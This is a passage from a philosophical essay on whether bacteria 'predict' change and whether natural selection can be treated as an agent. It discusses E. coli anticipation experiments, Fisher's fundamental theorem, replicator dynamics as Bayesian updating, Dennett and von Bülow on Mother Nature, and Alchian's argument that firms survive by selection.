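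The result rules out a fixed chemical tie, but it is weaker evidence about where the link came from. Cells that shut down respiration just before oxygen arrived grew badly, so selection would have weakened the link whatever its origin. Tagkopoulos and colleagues concede that some unknown feature of life in the wild, other than the passage into the gut, might explain the link. They also call it "associative learning", although the population changed because mutants outgrew the rest, not because any single cell learned.

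The link also works in both directions. When oxygen fell, the cells turned on genes that protect against heat, although in nature the warmth comes first. The team suggest that *E. coli* uses signals that occur together to confirm where it is. If so, the link is better evidence that the cell associates warmth with low oxygen than that it expects one to follow the other.

### Lactose before maltose

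*E. coli* meets lactose near the start of the small intestine and maltose near the end, about three hours later according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that lactose turns on the genes for digesting both sugars, whereas maltose turns on only the maltose genes. They found a similar asymmetry in yeast, where stresses typical of early fermentation protect the cells against later stresses, but not the reverse.

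Mitchell and colleagues also showed that microbes exposed to the earlier stimulus did better when they met the later one. This result bears directly on the ultimate reading. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, notes that Mitchell and colleagues did not directly measure how quickly the cells produced maltose enzymes after exposure to different sugars, so the time saved is partly inferred.

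The control experiment imitated one of Pavlov's, in which dogs that salivated at a bell because it had regularly come before food gradually stopped once food no longer followed. The bacteria grew for several months with lactose but no maltose, and according to Weizmann USA, they evolved to stop activating their maltose genes when they met lactose. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* infers that the response lowers the bacteria's fitness when no maltose follows. A useless response might also decay through random mutation, but lower fitness seems the likelier explanation for a loss within months.

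Other microbes behave similarly. Late in an infection, the cholera bacterium turns on genes it will need in open water. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starts building fruiting bodies when nutrients decline, before they run out, and *The cognitive cell* notes that it stops if the supply improves. The evidence for *E. coli* itself is thin. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* counted only two earlier studies reporting anticipation in that species.

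### When preparing pays

Suppose that preparing costs a cell *c*, and that being ready is worth *b* more than starting only when the second condition arrives. Let *p* be the probability that the second condition follows the signal. A cell that prepares pays *c* every time and gains *b* in a fraction *p* of cases, so on average it gains

*pb* − *c*

Preparing is beneficial on average when *pb* is greater than *c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, *p* must be greater than 0.2. In the flasks that contained only lactose, *p* was zero, so with these values each preparation was a net loss of 2. Preparing did more harm in the reversed oxygen experiment, because it switched off what the cells were about to need.

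A cell could also make the maltose enzymes all the time. Let *q* be the probability that the second condition arrives when there has been no signal. Preparing without a signal gains *qb* − *c* on average, which is a loss if *q* is below *c*/*b*. Preparing only after the signal is therefore better than both always preparing and never preparing only if *c*/*b* lies between *q* and *p*. With the same numbers, lactose is worth responding to if maltose arrives more than a fifth of the time after lactose and less than a fifth of the time without it.

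The formula uses the probability that exposure to maltose will follow exposure to lactose. This could be well below 1 even if, as *Biological Prescience* says, exposure to lactose always precedes exposure to maltose in the gut.

Real signals can fail to appear before stress, or appear when no stress follows. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) modelled how cells in such conditions could evolve to respond only with a certain probability. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports that the costs and benefits of preparing for the loss of a preferred nutrient differ between strains of one yeast species.

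Because the threshold is low, a cell that prepares for a condition isn't necessarily predicting it. If *p* is 0.3, a cell that always prepares gains 1 on average, although seven preparations in ten are wasted. Similarly, a woman who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% is preparing for rain without predicting it. If selection favoured a response, the second condition came often enough for preparing to help on average, but it may still have been unlikely.

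### Where the connection is stored

In *E. coli*, selection has in effect stored the correlation between lactose and later maltose in the arrangement by which some molecules turn genes on or off, though no cell keeps a count of how often one sugar has followed the other. The raw material was probably common. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* explains that proteins which regulate one set of genes often bind loosely to the control sites of others. If lactose happened to affect the maltose genes in this way, cells with this effect would have had an advantage in the gut and passed it on to their descendants.

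Tagkopoulos and colleagues also evolved simulated cells, whose wiring they could trace completely. In one simulated environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals alone, but not after both together. Making the protein that harvests the food took a lot of energy, so a successful cell had to make it at the right time. The cells' networks started out random and changed by random mutation. The best network ended with 31 links, 11 of them essential.

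In that network, the first signal makes the cell produce a protein called P2. P2 starts the production of a second protein but also keeps it from changing into its active, food-harvesting form. When the signal ends, P2 breaks down quickly, and the second protein becomes active at about the time the food arrives. The other signal works in a similar way, with a different protein in place of P2. If both signals arrive together, they inactivate both intermediate proteins, and the cell makes no harvesting protein.

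Tagkopoulos and colleagues say that such networks form "internal representations" of their environments. The best candidate is the amount of P2, which changes with the signal, guides the response, and could be called mistaken if the food failed to appear. But it may represent the signal that has just passed rather than the food to come, since both are part of the chain of events that made the response succeed. The frog's tongue-snap raised the same difficulty.

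The wiring itself is a weaker candidate for a representation. A doorbell's button is wired to the bell because visitors press buttons, but nothing in the house uses the wire as a source of information about visitors. Similarly, the link between lactose and the maltose genes exists because bacteria meet lactose before maltose in the gut, but the cell doesn't seem to use the link as a source of information about the gut.

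In *Inherited representations are read in development* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that genes carry representational content in a tightly limited sense, based on the transmission of DNA down the generations and its role in natural selection. He also holds that an organism can read this information as it develops. On this view, the DNA of *E. coli* might carry content like "maltose follows lactose", and the cell might read it when it turns on the genes. *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* examines whether gene expression counts as reading in Shea's sense, and concludes that no acts of reading occur in development.

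One reason for doubt is that a cell whose DNA had the same sequence by pure accident, with no history in any gut, would turn on its maltose genes in response to lactose in just the same way. If the DNA's content depends on history, and that history makes no difference to what the cell now does, then the DNA hardly guides the response because of what it stands for. But this argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to animals' beliefs. Millikan also bases their content on history, and an accidental duplicate of a plover would presumably flutter just as the original does.

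A better reason is that the lactose link always does the same thing, so saying that the cell represents the coming maltose would explain little that the link doesn't explain already. By contrast, a traveller who believes that the last train leaves at ten may hurry, telephone a friend or book a room, depending on what else she believes and wants. Even if the cell did represent the coming maltose, that would not amount to a goal, any more than the wasp's possible record of other females' eggs does.

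### A gene that mutates when lineages need it to

Preparation can also be spread over many cells in a line of descent. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms. One makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other doesn't. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. Mats favour mutants that live in them without making cellulose themselves. Those mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours cells that can colonise the surface.

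The team started every tube from a single colony, so the other form had to arise each time by mutation. After six days, or three when the next form had to be the mat-builders, they looked for a colony of the other form and used it to start the next tube. A lineage that had not produced one counted as dead, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. The experiment ran for three years, with four groups of eight lineages.

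One group died out. In two others, lineages took over after losing genes that repair DNA, which raised mutation rates throughout the genome by 300 times or more. The remaining group evolved something more precise, and by the end of 80 switches a single regulatory gene accounted for 59% of all its changes of form. Most of those changes involved a seven-letter DNA sequence, GGTGCCC.

Cells read a gene in groups of three letters. One extra copy of the seven-letter sequence puts every later group out of step, so the gene stops working and the cell makes cellulose. If a descendant loses the extra copy, or gains two more for a total of 21 added letters, the groups line up again and cellulose production stops. Copying errors are much more common where a sequence repeats, because the two DNA strands can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. With six copies, these errors occurred in the gene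 over 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. Lineages in the group died at 26% of switches before changes in the repeat became common, and at 10% afterwards.

A stricter follow-up shows how selection produced this. The team started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy and gave them a day to make each switch. Most made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those died at the second. The survivors had made the first switch by gaining copies. After ten switches, they averaged eight extra copies, and some had sixteen.

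On the first day, cells that had lost copies and cells that had gained them had the same form, and the experimenters treated them alike. They differed only in how readily their descendants would mutate back. Cells gain and lose copies whether or not the change will help, and lineages died only after they had failed, so neither mutation nor selection involved foresight. Yet the survivors were well equipped for the next switch because they had inherited a structure that made the required form likely. Lineages without that structure had died at earlier switches. Some theorists liken selection to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that fitted it. In the Max Planck Society release *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey speaks more cautiously of "what appears to be 'foresight'".

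Unlike that of *E. coli*, this kind of anticipation needs no signal. The mutable gene keeps producing some cells of the other form whatever the conditions, so the lineage is ready for a change with no indication of when it will come. More frequent switching did, however, favour a longer repeat.

The ultimate reading must also separate what helped cells from what helped lineages. Before the repeat expanded, several mutations had made the gene more active, which also made it more prone to copying errors. Barnett and colleagues found that each of these mutations spread because it gave the cell the form that selection favoured at the time, so the gene did not first become more active in order to mutate faster. Surviving lineages do have many copies of the repeat in order to switch quickly, because quick switching is why those lineages survived. The team admit that the strict selection they enforced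 between lineages is probably rare in nature. They think disease-causing bacteria face something close to it, since these bacteria must repeatedly get past a host's immune system, and many of them have mutable genes of this sort.

### Taking the verbs literally

Carrie Figdor would take "predicts" literally. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends Literalism, the view that when scientists use psychological verbs of bacteria, plants or neurons, they mean them literally and refer to the same capacities that people have. Her examples in *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates* (2017) include neurons that prefer, plants that decide and bacteria that communicate linguistically. She thinks the literal interpretation should be the default, and that we can then learn directly from research on these cases what the capacities are.

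Figdor argues, in part, that scientists have good reasons for extending psychological verbs beyond people. Sometimes the behaviour is similar in kind, as with plants and bacteria. Sometimes a mathematical model built for one case also fits another, as when a model of learning from errors in predicted reward fits the activity of neurons. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she adds that people don't set the standard for what has a mind just because we first learn about minds from them. We already accept that they don't set the standard for perception. She also argues against the views that sentences using the verbs this way are nonsense, metaphor or a technical shorthand for behaviour.

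Figdor's book responds to two worries about the consequences of her view. If neurons have preferences, a scientist who explains a person's preferences by her neurons may seem to be putting little people in her head. And if agency is everywhere, human beings may seem to lose their special moral standing, though this is no reason to think such attributions are false. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different problem, that Figdor's attention to similarities may hide as much as it reveals.

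*What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most of these uses extend senses the verbs already had, possibly behaviourist ones. A behaviourist sense concerns only what a thing does, so a sentence can be literally true in that sense without being evidence of a shared inner capacity. This seems the most damaging criticism, because Figdor's conclusion wouldn't follow even if she is right about scientists' sincerity. A shared model doesn't help her much either. One equation can describe both a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit, but the pendulum carries no current. Figdor would have to show that the model captures what makes something a preference in people, which is the point in dispute.

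"Predicts" has a familiar literal sense that involves no mind, as in "a falling barometer predicts rain". In that sense the signal, warmth, predicts low oxygen for *E. coli*. Saying that the bacterium itself predicts low oxygen adds that it responds to the signal in a way that is useful only if the oxygen falls. This can be true on the behavioural reading, and the history that makes it true on the ultimate reading also explains what it would mean for the prediction to fail. "Prepares for" is safer, since it doesn't imply that the condition is likely.

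"Wants" has no such sense. By Bennett's rule, a want belongs in an explanation only if it unites responses that otherwise have nothing in common, and turning on one set of genes when one sugar is present is a single response to a single stimulus. The bacteria from the lactose-only flasks had stopped preparing for maltose when they met lactose, and in that sense no longer predicted it, but nobody would infer that they had stopped wanting maltose or that their ancestors had ever wanted it.

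## Natural selection described as an agent

Biologists and philosophers often say that natural selection wants things, usually calling it Mother Nature. She is supposed to want reproductive success, to believe that good eyesight helps animals achieve it, and to foresee nothing. On the ultimate reading she wants nothing, because no earlier selection process kept natural selection for what it achieved. She could want reproductive success only on the behavioural reading, which requires selection to change populations as an agent with that aim would. Her beliefs need separate treatment, because some theorists think an evolving population has a state that changes exactly as a rational person's beliefs do.

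### What Mother Nature would want

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, tries to work out Mother Nature's wants and beliefs before arguing that we need not attribute any to her. He compares her to a farmer who breeds animals for a particular trait. The trait she favours is the ability to reproduce more successfully than other members of the population, and she favours other traits only because they contribute to it. She may want good eyesight in one population but small eyes or none in another that lives in dark caves, where the animals can put the resources to better use.

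Describing natural selection as an agent only makes sense for one population at a time. Selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping predators, and von Bülow can't think of a convincing goal that would make it rational to do both. Across the whole living world, then, selection lacks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an organism.

Describing selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", requires some quantity that selection consistently raises, even within a single population. The usual candidate is mean fitness. Its usual basis is R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930), which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it can't be negative. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* draws the common conclusion that in a very large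 population without mutation, mean fitness never decreases.

This is correct in the simplest case. Suppose half of an asexual population is type A, averaging 1.2 offspring each, and half is type B, averaging 0.8. Mean fitness is 1. In the next generation 60% are A and 40% are B, so mean fitness rises to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. According to *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025), the increase over one generation is the variance in fitness divided by the mean, here 0.04/1. Fisher's version, without the division, holds if we measure fitness as a continuous growth rate.

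Mutation complicates the result. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, proves that when each type's fitness is fixed, the change in mean fitness is

Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E[*wτ*]/*w̄*

Here *w* is a type's fitness, *w̄* is the mean, E stands for an average over the population, and *τ* is the average amount by which mutation changes the fitness of a parent's offspring. If most mutations are harmful, the second term is negative, and mean fitness stops rising when the two terms cancel. Above a certain mutation rate, selection can't maintain the fittest type.

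### When selection lowers fitness

A more serious problem is that an individual's fitness often depends on who else is in the population. Suppose that asexual organisms meet in random pairs. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If *p* is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator averages 3*p* offspring and a defector averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector always does better, by 1 + *p*, so defectors spread. Mean fitness is

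*p*(3*p*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

This equals 3 when everyone cooperates and falls steadily with *p* to 1 when everyone defects. Once the first defector appears, selection takes the population from 3 to 1 without further mutation.

*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes a real case in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When two strains compete inside the same host cell, the defector does better than the other strain while it is rare, but average fitness is lower once it has taken over.

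All of this is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which covers only part of the change in fitness. The biologist Steven Frank explains in *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) that Fisher attributed to selection only the change that comes from some hereditary types becoming more common, with each type's effect on fitness held constant. Frank, following Fisher, counts the rest as a change in the environment, even when the population's own evolution caused it. We can separate the two parts in a population of 90% cooperators.

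| | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation | 0.90 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| Next generation, if each type's fitness stayed the same | 0.84 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| Next generation, in fact | 0.84 | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |

The theorem concerns the rise from 2.89 to 3.00, which again equals the variance divided by the mean. But both types now meet more defectors, and this lowers everyone's fitness by more than selection raised the mean.

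Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, pictured selection as moving a population up a hill whose height is mean fitness, and he repeatedly cited Fisher's theorem in support. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Frank quotes Fisher protesting that he had never written about mean fitness. Fisher objected that Wright made selection look "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species".

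Understood this way, the theorem is true but much weaker than people have taken it to be. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), the mathematician John Baez quotes Warren Ewens's verdict that it "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Baez proves a modified theorem that relates the variance in fitness to how fast the mix of types changes. He concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

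Natural selection therefore optimises mean fitness only in some conditions. Where fitnesses are fixed and harmful mutations are rare, it reliably raises mean fitness, and "Mother Nature wants fit organisms" is roughly true on the behavioural reading. Among the cooperators and defectors, the claim is false, because an agent who wanted the organisms to reproduce well would have protected the cooperators.

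We could keep the sentence true by saying that she only wants whichever type is currently reproducing faster to become more common, but that just describes selection again. Bennett's rule for ascribing wants would also exclude this want, because a single operation, multiplying each type by its fitness, already covers every case, and ascribing a want would not unify them any further.

### Selection in the form of Bayes's rule

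Bayes's rule tells a person how to revise her confidence in a hypothesis when she gets new evidence. Her new confidence should be her old confidence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose she has picked one of two bags at random. In one, 60% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 40% are. She draws a red marble. Her confidence that she has the redder bag should go from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6/0.5, which is 0.6.

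The rule for how a type's share of the population changes, which biologists call the replicator equation, has the same form:

new share = old share × fitness/mean fitness

For type A above, this gives 0.5 × 1.2/1 = 0.6, and for type B it gives 0.5 × 0.8/1 = 0.4. If the woman puts the marble back and draws red again, her confidence rises to 0.69, and after another generation A's share is also 0.69, because both calculations multiply the odds by 1.5 at each step.

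Iacovacci reports that Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi noticed the match independently in 2009. Harper's paper, *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), matches a population's response to its environment with a person's response to evidence. A type's share of the population corresponds to confidence in a hypothesis, and its fitness to how probable that hypothesis makes the evidence.

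Campbell (2016) argued in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* that any process involving a Bayesian update is by definition Bayesian inference, and that natural selection qualifies because it involves such an update. He concluded that people are wrong to restrict Bayesian inference to human minds.

In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), however, Frank called the analogy as it then stood "little more than a match of labels" and thought it had told biologists nothing significant about selection. Iacovacci points out that the replicator equation describes any quantities that grow in proportion to their size and are expressed as shares of the total. If someone puts £50 in each of two funds, and one gains 20% while the other loses 20%, she ends up with 60% of her money in the first. The shares change according to Bayes's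 rule, but the process doesn't require any beliefs about the funds.

The match is also incomplete. Shalizi had claimed only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, and in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) he calls it an especially simple case of that equation. The probability of drawing a red marble from the redder bag doesn't depend on how confident anyone already is about which bag it is. But fitness can depend on how common each type is. When 90% of the population cooperates, a defector has 1.7 times as many offspring as a cooperator, and this ratio grows as cooperators become rarer. The Bayesian equivalent would be evidence that favoured a hypothesis more strongly the more probable the hypothesis already was.

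Mutation also breaks the match, because it changes the shares without any evidence. According to Iacovacci, *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection followed by mutation corresponds to a step in tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time. Someone tracking a submarine, for example, revises her estimate of its position when she hears an echo, then spreads her confidence over nearby places to allow for its movement. Mutation similarly spreads a population over nearby types. But the tracker relies on what she knows about how submarines move, whereas mutation doesn't generally depend on how environments change. The bacteria that Barnett and colleagues evolved were a near exception, because selection among lineages had made the mutation they needed very common.

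If an evolving population has a belief, the best candidate for the inner state is the set of shares that each type makes up, since past conditions shaped those shares and they affect what happens next. It's much less clear what a share could stand for. Suppose a woman has one of two bags and is 60% confident that it is the redder one. Her hypotheses exclude each other, because she has only one of the bags. But if 60% of a population of beetles are green and 40% are brown, both types exist, and 60% isn't the probability that the beetles are green. The share of green beetles does carry some information about how well green suits the surroundings, but that isn't enough to make it a representation, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it. Green beetles produce the next generation of green beetles by breeding, and the number they produce doesn't depend on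 their share standing for anything.

The proximate reading therefore fails, though we can still accept Campbell's conclusion in a weak sense. If "inference" covers every process of the right mathematical form, then both selection and what happens to the money in the two funds count as inference.

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) contrasts its model, in which the replicator equation itself performs the Bayesian update, with work by Patra and colleagues on players who meet repeatedly in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those players use Bayes's rule to infer an opponent's strategy, and selection then acts on the players in the usual way. Such a player would have a representation of the opponent's strategy that can be wrong and that guides its next move. Selection might well produce such players, but that wouldn't give selection itself any beliefs.

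### Could Mother Nature be wrong?

Von Bülow has a different argument against attributing beliefs to Mother Nature, which doesn't depend on Bayes's rule. He supposes that she "believes" good eyesight aids reproduction when keen-eyed animals have more young than the rest. She would "believe" something false if such a pattern arose by accident. For example, animals with poor eyesight might have more young through luck, or because lightning happened to strike the keen-eyed ones.

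Sharp eyesight could lose ground by chance when only a few animals have it. In a large population over many generations, this is so unlikely that biologists who thought they saw it happening would look for a hidden cause, such as a harmful side effect of the gene. Von Bülow says that Mother Nature can therefore have false hunches but not stable false beliefs. We never need to explain a trait by saying that she mistakenly believed it would help, because we can explain it without mentioning belief, by saying that she chose it because it did help.

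Von Bülow overstates his point when he says that every belief Mother Nature has "solidified" by making a gene universal in a population is true. As Iacovacci notes, random drift and other non-adaptive forces shape most evolutionary change at the molecular level, so a gene can become universal without having helped its carriers. But biologists explain such genes by chance and would gain nothing by adding that Mother Nature had misjudged them, so von Bülow's main point still holds.

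A better reply is that populations lag behind a changing environment. Suppose that type A are large-eyed fish and type B are small-eyed fish, living in a river where their fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. Starting from equal shares, 98% of the fish have large eyes after ten generations. A flood then strands them in a dark cave, where the fitnesses are reversed. Small-eyed fish take another ten generations to recover to half the population, and until then most of the fish have the worse kind of eyes. It seems natural to say that Mother Nature still believes what used to be true. This mistake lasts, and it is not due to luck. Dennett similarly says that adaptive mechanisms in general, even at their best, "lag slightly behind reality".

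Von Bülow could answer that on his account her belief consists in letting the large-eyed fish have more young, and this stops in the first generation in the cave. Only the make-up of the population lags. To count the make-up as her belief, we would have to accept the Bayesian analogy, in which the shares of each type are a record of past evidence. Even then, the fish's descent from ancestors in a lit river is enough to explain their eyes. A person's outdated belief can lead to many different actions, as the traveller's belief about the last train could, whereas a population stranded in a cave multiplies each type by its fitness, as it would anywhere else.

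### No foresight, but perhaps learning

The remark that Mother Nature foresees nothing is the least controversial of the three, though it is equally true of any inanimate object. It is useful mainly because her name suggests foresight. Von Bülow explains that every step in evolution has to be an improvement, so selection can't pass through a temporary decline to reach something better later. Dennett adds that selection only filters. It keeps a suitable variation if one arises, but nothing ensures that one arises when the population needs it. The cooperators' fate is another example of this lack of foresight, since each gain for a defector worsens the population's later prospects.

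Some theorists argue that evolution learns. Iacovacci traces this idea from the Bayesian analogy to Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry, who argued in 2016 that evolving systems become better able to learn as they grow more complex. In 2019, Czégel and colleagues interpreted selection at several levels, such as cells and organisms, as Bayesian inference with several layers. In 2025, Bettencourt and colleagues proposed redefining fitness as the likelihood in Bayes's rule.

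*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) starts from a general mathematical theory of learning and argues that gene copying and natural selection both emerge from it, which reverses the usual order of explanation. This doesn't by itself give selection a goal. In the mathematical sense, a system learns if it changes in a way that reduces some measure of error, and we still have to ask what that measure is and whether the system represents it.

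*Natural Induction* suggests that natural selection has been credited with some adaptation that another process produces. It describes a purely physical network whose connections give way under strain and keep some of the deformation. Repeated disturbances change the network so that it gets better at settling into arrangements with less strain. In living things, selection may act on a network of interactions that controls an organism's development. If development gets better at adapting with experience for the same reason, the paper argues, we should credit the feedback in the network rather than variation and selection. Learning would then happen in the organism rather than in the selection process, and evidence that something represents a goal would have to come from studying how organisms develop.

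Iacovacci thinks evolution is better understood as causal inference than as learning. When an asexual parent has a mutant offspring, the two share nearly all their genes and live in the same environment, so the parent is like an untreated patient in a drug trial and the offspring like a treated one. If the parent's fitness is 1.0 and the offspring's is 1.1, the mutation's effect is 0.1. On this view, selection keeps mutations whose effects are not negative. The comparison is valid only if mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, and one organism's fitness does not depend on another's mutations. Iacovacci acknowledges that the second condition fails in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

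This account usefully includes mutation, and it clearly explains why a biologist can learn what a mutation does from parents and their offspring. But the word "inference" seems to fit the biologist better than the population. In a drug trial, somebody compares the two groups and draws a conclusion, whereas in a population the mutant's descendants just become more or less common.

### The selection stance

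Dennett claims that we can fully understand evolution only from the intentional stance, as if Mother Nature recognised reasons and acted on them, though he readily admits that she represents nothing. According to von Bülow, Dennett wants the reasons behind adaptations to be real and supposes that this requires somebody to have appreciated them. But a plover's display benefits its young whether or not anyone notices. Von Bülow argues that the reason for the display is real as long as someone could notice the connection between the display and that benefit, and make use of it.

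Dennett also describes our capacity to think about things as derived from natural selection, which he calls "blind and unrepresenting". Von Bülow agrees that our thoughts must come from something blind, but sees no reason to say that this source has intentions of its own, since people can be the first things in the chain to have them.

The design stance doesn't suit the process either. Someone who digs up a hammer head can infer the shape of the missing handle, because the parts of a well-designed tool fit together. Nobody can infer one part of natural selection from another. It is slow and wasteful, and mutation supplies it with unsorted variants. Regularly producing an effect isn't enough to give it a function, because then everything with a regular effect would have one.

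Von Bülow therefore proposes a simpler "selection stance", between the physical stance and the design stance. Someone who takes it assumes only that a process keeps filtering a set of items in favour of some quality and makes progress over the long run. We can still use the higher stances on the products of the process, though not on the process itself, for instance to work out why a predator would chase a bird that seems injured. He suggests the selection stance would also suit computer programs that breed solutions to a problem, the immune system's selection of antibodies, and animals that repeat whatever has brought them rewards.

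The proposal avoids crediting selection with beliefs or a design, while keeping what is useful in talk of what Mother Nature wants. Its assumption of progress needs care, though. Von Bülow thinks selection favours the ability to outbreed rivals, and defectors are better at this than cooperators. But once only defectors remain, none of them outbreeds the others, and each has a third as many offspring as each cooperator once had. "Progress" here can only mean that better competitors replace worse ones. Von Bülow also admits that he isn't sure whether he has described a stance in Dennett's sense or just an abstract theory of selection, though the difference matters little in practice.

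### Darwinian paranoia

Okasha thinks biologists should stop treating natural selection as an agent, although he accepts treating an organism as one when its traits serve a single goal. He objects that talk of Mother Nature encourages people to think of evolution as heading towards ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms, not simply that natural selection lacks a mind, which was central to Fodor's argument about what selection is for. Veit agrees with Okasha and notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended talk of selection as an agent.

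Others think talk of agents in evolution is a trap in general. The biologist Richard Francis coined "Darwinian paranoia", and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used it in 2009 for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. According to Godfrey-Smith, we find such explanations almost addictive because they engage the mental habits we use for dealing with other people. Once we have explained something by an agenda, we are reluctant to accept a list of causes instead, and if the agenda turns out to be wrong, we look for another.

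*Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) supports this with a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. They showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger shape, and the viewers attributed goals and intentions to the shapes. This shows that people see agents too easily, so finding it illuminating to talk of Mother Nature's wants is poor evidence that it is. The experiment doesn't show that such talk has misled biologists.

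Dennett called the word "paranoia" in Godfrey-Smith's book a brilliant stroke of propaganda, and complained that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" but found none. Veit thought the demand for examples was fair and tried to provide them.

Veit's first example is *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the mat-building bacterium that Barnett and colleagues later used. Some cells live in a mat without helping to build it, and biologists call them "cheats" because they benefit from the mat while weakening it. Eventually the mat collapses. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats could also help mats reproduce, since they can leave and found new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues later found that groups whose life cycle used cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them. Veit thinks Rainey and Kerr's idea looks almost obvious in hindsight, and that the word "cheat"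 made it harder to think of.

His other example comes from the fruiting bodies of *Myxococcus xanthus*, in which only some cells survive as spores. One strain could make viable spores only by relying on others. It caused cooperation to break down, but then mutated into a strain that could make them alone and outcompeted the rest. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with neutral words such as "producers" and "non-producers".

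These examples are weaker than Veit needs. He doesn't identify anyone who rejected the right hypothesis because of the word "cheat", and Rainey and Kerr even put it in their title, *Cheats as first propagules*. The word also expresses moral disapproval, which may do more harm than the idea that a cell has a strategy. Veit claims only that talk of agents makes some true hypotheses look unattractive, not that it blocks new ones altogether.

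Godfrey-Smith had a more theoretical objection, which Veit also defends. Evolution doesn't require anything to persist through the generations, only that new individuals resemble earlier ones to some degree. But an agent with a long-term goal has to last long enough to reach it, or at least leave copies of itself that do, so people who think of evolution as a contest between agents will look for something that persists. Dawkins found it in the gene. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the demand for a lasting agent comes from the metaphor, and a biologist may mistake it for a discovery about evolution.

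Veit's two cases, like Godfrey-Smith's, concern cells and genes, while Okasha's warning was about the process of selection. The best candidate for harm from describing the process as an agent is the belief that selection always raises mean fitness, since anyone who imagines that Mother Nature wants fit organisms will find it hard to expect a population of cooperators to decline. But Wright had equations to support his picture of a population climbing a hill, and Veit offers no case in which the metaphor, rather than a misreading of the mathematics, led a biologist to that mistake.

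## Firms and pricing programs that act as if they maximise profit

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, and critics have long replied that managers don't know enough to do so. One defence of the assumption is that selection leaves only the firms whose behaviour happened to be profitable, whatever their managers intended. Unlike bacteria, firms contain people who have goals, but on this argument economists can predict what firms do without knowing those goals.

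### Alchian's survivors

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that "maximise profit" is often an instruction nobody could follow. Suppose a firm must choose between two projects, one with a higher average return but a wider spread of possible results. Each project offers a range of outcomes, so it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. The manager can prefer one range to the other only if she has some attitude to risk, and the instruction to maximise profit doesn't specify one. So on the proximate reading, "the firm chose the project in order to maximise profit" may not name a definite goal for anyone to represent.

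To survive, a firm only has to make a profit, and it can do that by being better than its actual competitors, however poor they are. Firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call their drivers far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even though no driver has changed course.

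An economist can use this kind of reasoning to predict the effect of higher wages. Suppose every businessman says in a survey that he doesn't adjust his workforce when wages rise. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital will still have lower costs than the rest, so more of them will survive, and the average firm will come to use less labour. Even if all these answers are true, they don't refute the prediction.

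Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long life as proof of foresight. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, luck alone would keep about a hundred pairs playing.

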